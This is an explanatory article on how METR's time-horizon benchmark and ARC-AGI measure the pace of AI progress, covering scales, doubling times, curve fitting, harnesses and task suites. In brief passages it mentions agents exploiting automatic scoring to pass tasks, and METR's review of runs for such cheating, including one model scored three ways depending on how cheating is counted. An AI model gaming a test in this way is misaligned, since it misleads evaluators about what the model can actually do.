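# METR time horizons and ARC-AGI as indicators of how fast AI is progressing

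## What does it take to measure the rate of AI progress with a benchmark?

METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI are benchmarks, and anyone who argues about how fast AI is advancing is likely to cite one of them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles and, in its latest version, interactive environments, in which a system has to work out the rules without being told them.

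People are mostly interested in frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is far from one now. METR's test and the newest ARC-AGI evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. For example, an agent might run a program, read the error message, change a line and try again. To do this, a model needs a harness (METR calls it a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of steps. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise the score even if the model stays the same.

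### Two organisations and their tests

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organization whose staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to set it up. It had about 30 people in Berkeley, California, when The Indian Express profiled it in April 2026. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it relies heavily on free access to their models, and it works with public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. To measure time horizons, METR gives AI agents self-contained, automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times paid professionals on most of the same tasks. One task, speeding up a Python tool that tests trading strategies while keeping all its functions, takes human programmers about eight hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure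 AI performance*. METR chose to measure task length because agents seemed to fail less from lack of skill at any single step than from trouble stringing many steps together, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the benchmark, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Wall Street investors study METR's chart of the results for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes the science on AI capabilities and risks for policymakers. Part of the chart's appeal must be that fund managers and ministers who have never looked at a benchmark can understand hours of human work.

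The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a benchmark created in 2019 by François Chollet, who also created the Keras software library. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what a skilled person can.) In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a $1 million competition around it. More than 1,400 teams took part (McKay, 2025, *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*), and the competition became a foundation the following year. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are simple for people but still hard for the best AI systems. A machine can pass many exams using stored knowledge and practised patterns, so an ARC-AGI task requires it to work out an unfamiliar rule, either from a few examples or, in ARC-AGI-3, by trying things out. The foundation cares about how efficiently a system does this, so its *Leaderboard*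 plots scores against cost per task. Researchers took an interest partly because the puzzles remained hard for AI. By ARC Prize's own history, the top score on the private test set was 30% in 2023 and 53% in 2024. ARC Prize also counted at least eight organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve ARC-AGI in 2024. That year it tested OpenAI's o3 model and joined the livestream at which OpenAI announced it. According to the foundation's entry at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are users too. ARC Prize also wants to guide regulators, though its influence on them is harder to document than METR's.

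### Why one score is not a rate

In September 2026, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7%. That score measures how well one model did on one set of tasks, not how fast AI is progressing. Measuring the rate of progress requires testing models from several dates on a fixed scale and seeing how the results change over time. The percentage score, which most benchmarks produce, is a poor scale for this.

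Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 equally hard tasks and models improve at a constant rate, so that each year the newest model's odds of solving a given task are seven times those of the previous year's newest model. Odds of 1 to 7 mean one success for every seven failures, which is a score of 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain on the year before (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
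| 1 | 1 to 343 | 0.3% | – |
| 2 | 1 to 49 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | 12.5% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 5 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% | 37.5 |
| 6 | 49 to 1 | 98% | 10.5 |
| 7 | 343 to 1 | 99.7% | 1.7 |

The percentage can barely change near 0% and near 100%, so someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the field was stuck in year 2, had a breakthrough in year 4, and had stopped progressing by year 7. Noise makes this worse. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the last two rows would differ by less than two tasks, and a couple of faulty questions could hide that difference.

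Something similar happened to MMLU, a broad exam for language models that covers history, law, genetics and many other subjects. According to Lee, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when random guessing would get 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the real ceiling is near 93%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and it no longer separates them.

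When models score near the maximum on an exam, researchers usually introduce a harder one, which interrupts the record of progress. In early 2025 they released Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at the time, o3-mini, scored 13.4%. That same year, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU. These scores don't show that GPT-4.1 was seven times as able as o3-mini, because the exams differ and there is no way to convert a score on one into a score on the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concludes that no long trend line can be drawn when the measuring system changes every year or two.

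METR got around this by putting very different tasks on one scale, the time a person needs to complete them. It combined three collections of tasks, the easiest of which take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds and the hardest many hours. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can then appear on the same chart, at about two seconds and about three hours. However, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim about speed needs a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no measure of AI capability has one. The invented example avoids this problem only by assuming that odds are the right measure of ability.

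Even a good common scale only works where it has enough tasks. To place a model on it, testers need easy tasks that the model mostly solves and hard ones that it mostly fails. METR began to run short of hard ones in early 2026. Its longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the specific number literally. As this benchmark saturates, its estimates become much more uncertain, rather than bunching under a ceiling as MMLU scores do, so a real acceleration becomes hard to tell from a fluke.

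METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" too. The next update came in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

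The test conditions also have to stay the same from one model to the next. A score depends on the harness, how much text the model's budget lets it produce, the number of attempts and what the testers count as cheating. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. If that score were compared with one from an older model that had no notes, some of the apparent progress would be due to the notes.

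Testers can't keep conditions exactly the same for every model, and doing so may not even be desirable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's testers choose a suitable harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. Using one harness for every model could understate the abilities of a model it doesn't suit. The testers then run each task six times, within limits on text and time, and people review the runs that look like cheating. When METR moved to a larger task set and different testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, and their horizons shifted somewhat. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's explanatory notes but about 3 hours in Lee's account of the later chart, presumably because of this change. To measure the rate of progress after changing a test, testers have to rerun old models on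 the new test, as METR did, because combining old scores with new ones would count the change of test as progress.

### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

Suppose a benchmark meets these conditions and yields time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, each six months after the last. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, the series forms a curve that starts nearly flat and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 takes up as much space as the step from 10 hours to 20. The series forms a straight line on this axis, and the line's slope is the rate of growth.

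People usually state that rate as a doubling time, the period in which the quantity doubles. In the series above it is six months. For frontier models' time horizons, the doubling time comes from a trend line through many models. To turn it into growth per year, count how many doublings fit into 365 days and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

With a doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon grows about 3.4 times in a year (1.76 doublings). With 89 days, it grows about 17 times (4.1 doublings). The second doubling time is less than half the first, but the yearly growth is five times as large, so rounding a doubling time can noticeably change the implied growth. The Indian Express profile put the recent doubling time at "three to four months", which means growth of 16 times a year at three months and 8 times at four. Over two years, that becomes 256 times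 and 64 times. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, uses yearly factors instead, contrasting growth of about 10 times a year with about 3 times before 2024. These correspond to doubling times of roughly 110 and 230 days.

The doubling time can also be calculated from two models' time horizons. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or between 12 and 13 doublings, so the average doubling took a little over six months. Two points give only an average, so finding out whether the pace changed along the way requires the horizons of models released in between.

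Progress on time horizons accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter, which bends the line upward on a logarithmic chart. A horizon that doubles every six months adds more hours each year than the year before, so it appears to accelerate on a linear chart even though its growth rate is constant.

### Three questions in one sentence

These charts lead people to make claims like "AI is doubling every seven months," which conflates three questions with separate answers.

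A benchmark can measure what a model scores and how fast scores rise across a series of models. A score applies to a particular model, in a particular harness, on a particular set of tasks. Whether the measured rate is right depends on the scale and the test conditions. The rate can be known fairly well even when every score is uncertain. For instance, if the test overstates every model's score by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic axis is too high, but its slope is unaffected. METR's estimate for one model may also be sound while the trend remains uncertain, because the trend depends on which models and dates go into the fit.

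A third question is how well either number reflects what AI can do outside the test, and more precise answers to the other two do not settle it. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's work. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, and the people it times are closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. METR's chart already showed a frontier model with a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes comparisons like this as proof that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do at work. That conclusion may be premature, since the two sets of tasks differ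 in more than length. Still, going by OpenAI's figures, nobody could have predicted the success rate inside the company from METR's chart.

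## How does METR calculate a time horizon?

To calculate a time horizon, such as the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, METR times people on a large set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs (the human time). The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks now called TH1.0. METR kept the method when it expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 (TH1.1).

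### From three seconds to thirty hours

The tasks come from three collections. The shortest belong to SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single steps that programmers perform routinely. One, which takes about three seconds, is to pick the shell script from the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks to the original set, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from a few examples. RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning research problems that each take a working day. In one, people have eight hours to speed up a language model's training program without changing what the program does.

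METR wrote the SWAA tasks because older models can do almost none of the HCAST tasks. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task but solved 65% of SWAA, so without the short tasks it would have no measurable horizon. GPT-2 can't hold enough text in memory to work in METR's harness, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on all the longer tasks. To avoid favouring any model, they wrote 71 short tasks without trying a model on them, then dropped five that more than one human tester had failed. Most SWAA tasks take under 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over four minutes. Few tasks fall in between, so a horizon of one minute depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on results near that length.

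A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. Otherwise, anyone could create a year-long task by combining short ones. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. Debugging a complicated system is closer to a real long task, because each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have found earlier.

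For TH1.1, METR (2026) added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR shares only a small part of HCAST, and only on request, to keep the rest out of models' training data, so outsiders can't check the quality of most tasks.

### Timing the people

METR pays professionals to do the HCAST tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions and tools, and METR records their screens and voices to catch cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. They earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other testers. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but Witkin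 calls the sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's peers.

METR timed people differently on the SWAA tasks because the usual recording set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much error for a task that takes two seconds. METR employees did these tasks in a custom web application that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer.

METR combines several people's times on a task into one length by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. To calculate it, they multiply the n times together and take the nth root. If one tester needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as equally large deviations, which suits these data because most people finish within a moderate range and a few take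 several times longer. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

METR discards failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR argues that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored, or giving up because the pay scheme made it more profitable to try another task. That seems fair, but the people who would have needed longest are probably overrepresented among those who gave up, so discarding their attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues accept this and think it makes them underestimate the models. METR also expects an error in the other direction, since people who already know a project would be faster than METR's contractors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's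 time horizon trend*, points out that the analysis then treats each task's average time as exactly known, however few people it rests on.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the human testers, counting failures as they would for a model. The testers' time horizon was about an hour and a half, well below the eight hours one might expect given that METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, largely because of the pay scheme. Still, it is a reminder that a "two-hour task" is one that the *successful* testers finished in about two hours, and that others may have tried it and failed.

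RE-Bench sets the length of its tasks in advance instead of measuring it. Testers have eight hours to get the best score they can. The pass mark for models is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. Unlike the HCAST testers, they had access to AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

When METR has no reliable human time for a task, usually because no tester finished it under proper conditions, it uses an estimate. Researchers base the estimate on similar tasks that people did finish, or on trial runs in which someone completed the task to check that it works, but without the strict rules of a timed attempt. In the original set, 21 HCAST tasks had estimated times. Estimates matter most for the longest tasks, since METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. The horizons of the newest models therefore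 depend heavily on someone's judgement of how long a task would take.

### Running the model

METR chooses a harness for each model using a set of practice tasks, called the development set. Staff also use these tasks to fix failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. Because the practice tasks are separate from the test tasks, staff can't tune the harness to the test.

In the simplest harness, the model issues a command, the software executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A more elaborate harness, Triframe, has the model propose six next steps and score each twice, then carries out the step with the best average. Kwa and colleagues used Triframe for OpenAI's o1, which struggled with tools in the simple harness. They spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good results from o1 and about as long on the original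 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most other models got the standard harness with at most minor changes.

How much difference does the software make? METR found out when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing platform, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. It ran five models on the original tasks under both, and these are three of the results:

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
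|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |

METR compared scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference between the old and new harnesses for GPT-4o and o3, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concluded that the first two had performed slightly better with the old harness. On the enlarged task set, the three models METR compared had almost the same results with either harness. The effect is small compared with the growth in horizons over the years, but it could account for a 20% difference between two rival models.

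The agent attempts each test task six times (eight in the original study), starting from scratch each time, and a program inside the task scores the result. Some tasks are scored as pass or fail. Others are scored on a scale, and METR converts those scores into a pass or a fail using the same target it sets for the human testers. With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have been nearly two hours instead of about one. Kwa and colleagues rejected that figure because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half of the time.

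Scoring runs by program takes little effort, but a model can pass by exploiting the scoring. METR therefore looks for runs where this may have happened, using language models, keyword searches and staff review. Several people check the flagged runs and re-score them where necessary. They also check whether the model had enough text budget to finish its work. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repair.

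Before fitting the curve, METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. A model that is good at crosswords will probably do well on the whole family, so ten crossword tasks provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks would. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as 16 tasks and counting it as one.

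### From pass rates to a curve

METR now has, for every task, a human time and a set of passes and fails. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task in minutes, and p is the probability that the agent completes a task of that length. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and the left side is its natural logarithm, the log-odds. The height of the curve is set by a, so a more capable agent has a higher a if the slope is the same. The slope b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each time t doubles, log₂(t) goes up by 1 and the log-odds go down by b. METR fits a and b to each agent's results separately.

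At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0. The equation then gives log₂(t) = a/b, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon halved 1.386/b times.

Take an invented agent with b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, which makes a about 4.14. Its curve looks like this:

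| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

For the 80% horizon, 1.386 / 0.6 is 2.31 halvings, and 2^2.31 is about 5. Dividing 120 minutes by 5 gives about 24 minutes. The same runs would give this agent a two-hour horizon on METR's main chart and a 24-minute horizon on the 80% version.

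The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, b. With a steeper slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 46 minutes, and with a shallower slope of 0.4 it would be 11. The shallower the slope, the less sharply success drops off with task length, so the agent fails more short tasks but also completes more very long ones. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69, so the invented agent is fairly ordinary.

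The method borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for exams that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. These techniques usually infer a question's difficulty from how often test-takers get it wrong. METR instead sets a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, and estimates only the agent's ability. The result is in minutes rather than abstract points, and one agent's horizon doesn't shift when METR tests another. But METR has to assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that it fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

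### What a two-hour horizon means

According to METR's FAQ, a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often think it means that an agent can work for two hours on its own. The agent may need far less time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and partly because they have less to look up. An agent that runs all night does not necessarily have a long time horizon, because it may have spent the night on a task that a person could do in twenty minutes.

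The figure also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly about software, and not to everything a person can do in two hours. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that its method gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software would then have a horizon of one to three minutes on that kind of computer use. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. METR's software tasks are also tidier than most daily software work.

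*METR Time Horizons*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, makes a subtler mistake. It first describes the time horizon as the longest task that a model can complete, though its later account of the method is correct. The invented agent above completes nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fails about one in seven 15-minute tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and its horizon is one point on that curve, so it has no longest task in any useful sense.

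An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the others, or it could have an even chance on every task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, falls between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

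GPT-5 is much closer to the first agent than to the second. Its six runs all came out the same way on roughly two thirds of tasks, compared with only about 3% if every task were a coin flip. So the 50% mostly reflects which tasks the model can do, and human time is only a rough guide to that. Kwa and colleagues mention two tasks that were among the hardest for their length. In both, the agent has to guess a hidden function, and each probe is costly.

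Running such a model again after a failure can help on the third of tasks where it has mixed results, but not on the third where it always fails. A user can't tell from the time horizon which kind of task they have.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized claims about deep learning, called this a red herring in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that the tasks had run out only at an arbitrary 50% success rate, and that they left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% and even more at 95%. He also thinks that unreliability is the central problem of generative AI, and a chart of 50% success does not address it.

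METR publishes the 80% horizon next to the 50% one, but doesn't go up to 99%. It says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices in the method.

Horizons at high success rates are difficult to measure. For the invented agent with a two-hour horizon, the curve gives a 95% horizon of 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, which falls in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, where METR has hardly any data. Faulty tasks are just as much of a problem. If the scoring wrongly rejects good answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent passes only 98% of them and can't reach 99% at any task length. The same faults would barely change the 50% horizon.

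METR has good practical reasons for its choice, but they don't answer Marcus's objection. Something can be important even if it is hard to measure, and a 50% horizon clearly isn't evidence that a model is reliable. He is also right that an 80% threshold would give METR more headroom, though less than he implies. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, where METR has more tasks and better human times. But that factor of five is only 2.3 doublings, so if horizons keep doubling, switching to 80% only postpones the problem. METR also reads both horizons off one curve, and the 80% figure depends on the curve's slope, which is hard to estimate for a model that fails very few tasks.

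The dispute is about whether progress is equally fast at high reliability. METR expects that it is, because the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar. In the original study, the doubling times were 207 and 204 days, respectively. The equation supports this expectation if b stays the same from one model to the next, because horizons at every level of reliability, including 99%, then grow by the same factor.

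However, the 99% horizon is extremely sensitive to b. If the invented agent's successor had a 50% horizon of four hours instead of two, but a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6, its 80% horizon would rise from 24 to 35 minutes while its 99% horizon would fall from 36 seconds to 25. METR's main chart would show a full doubling, but someone who needed near-perfect work would find the new model slightly worse. There is no sign that this has happened, and the similar trends at 50% and 80% suggest that b has not changed much. But those trends can't show whether the curve still has the right shape at 99%, where a model might occasionally fail even very short tasks. Marcus complains that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's expectation may well be correct, but it extrapolates from a curve that METR has checked mostly in the middle.

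## How fast have time horizons grown?

Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the 50% time horizon of frontier models grew from two seconds to about a human working week, according to press reports of METR's latest update. If a working week is 40 hours, that is a 72,000-fold increase, or about 16 doublings averaging 171 days each. The pace varied, and METR changed its tasks, testing software and curve-fitting along the way, so people who say that horizons double every seven, four or three months may all be citing METR correctly.

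### Two seconds to a working week

| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | TH1.0 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 20 min (TH1.0) |
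| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 25 min (TH1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 27 min (TH1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart since May 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | – | about 4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | TH2 | about a working week | – | – |

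The 50% time horizons for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from the table METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the value for GPT-2. Lee gives the value for Opus 4.6, which he puts at about twice that of GPT-5.2. The table in this section leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR gave three values depending on how it counted suspected cheating.

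The 80% horizons rise much less smoothly than the 50% horizons. On the old TH1.0 tasks, the 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, from 138 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon went from 25 minutes to 27. tdo (2025) collected the 80% values for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, and the value for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

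Both pairs of numbers can be right only if Opus 4.5 has a flatter curve than GPT-5. METR's equation gives slopes of about 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Opus 4.5. If those curves held up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would have fallen from about 29 seconds for GPT-5 to 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. The invented agent's successor shows the same pattern, though Opus 4.5's flatter curve may be due to measurement error. The 80% horizon has since risen. Naam reads it off METR's chart as about four hours for Mythos Preview, roughly nine times the value for Opus 4.5 less than half a year earlier, though the two were measured on different suites.

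### The first year of the fit

METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days. In January 2026, METR published the following figures, with confidence intervals in brackets where it had calculated them:

| First year included | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

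The TH1.1 figure for the full period combines old and new values. METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it would have had to change its harness considerably to run those models again.

On the new suite, moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year if the fit starts with GPT-2 in 2019, about 7-fold if it starts in 2023, and 17-fold if it starts in 2024. If the growth rate had been constant, the starting year would make little difference apart from noise. The doubling time shortens with each later start on both suites, so growth probably sped up.

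The faster recent trend was suggested before most of the data that now support it, so it is harder to dismiss as the result of choosing a convenient starting point in a noisy series. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the 2025 paper already contained a hint, based on only six data points, that horizons were doubling every three to five months. Later models kept up that pace. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon on the old tasks rose from 56 to 289 minutes, doubling every 115 days.

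The doubling time for the full period barely reflects this speed-up, because one fast year has little effect on a trend line fitted to seven years of models. Adding the 2025 models only shortened the doubling time from 207 days to 196. METR could therefore write in January 2026 that growth over the past year had been "consistent with historical trends", on the same page that gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024.

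On METR's logarithmic chart, two straight lines with a bend somewhere around 2024 would describe the record better than one, though nobody could have placed the bend with any confidence at the time. In its FAQ, METR defends the single exponential because it fitted the data much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. However, that comparison used models released up to March 2025, before most of the faster growth. METR also noticed that the hybrid series looks slightly less straight than the old one.

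### Which models count

METR fits the trend only to models that were the state of the art when they came out. These include 17 of the 33 models with TH1.0 values and 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 values. This makes sense for measuring how fast the frontier moves, since companies also release small, cheap models that aren't meant to set records. But it leaves few data points, so a recent doubling time calculated from the last few records is very unstable.

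Adding a single model can substantially change the estimated doubling time, as happened at the end of 2025. In early December, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record on METR's chart, with a horizon of 173 minutes in METR's TH1.0 table. OpenAI's o3, released seven months before it, had a horizon of 94 minutes, so horizons seemed to be doubling every 247 days, slower than the historical trend. On 19 December, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. Calculated from o3 to this new record, the doubling time was 137 days. OpenAI and Anthropic had released the two record-setting models within a week of each other in November, so the apparent slowdown and the apparent acceleration cover roughly the same seven months.

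The trend also depends on which models METR tests. METR asks readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because its staff have limited time and prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. In the summer of 2026, its page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR skips a record-setting model, the improvement doesn't appear on the chart until METR tests the next model. This delay has little effect on a growth rate measured over seven years, but it considerably affects one measured over six months.

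### What new tasks did to old models

METR re-tested older models on the enlarged TH1.1 suite, so the effect of the change is visible model by model:

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
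| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. Six of these seven new values lie within the old confidence intervals. The exception is the November version of GPT-4. On the old tasks, its horizon was more than 50% longer than the March version's, but on the new tasks the two are nearly equal, so the apparent progress over those eight months disappears.

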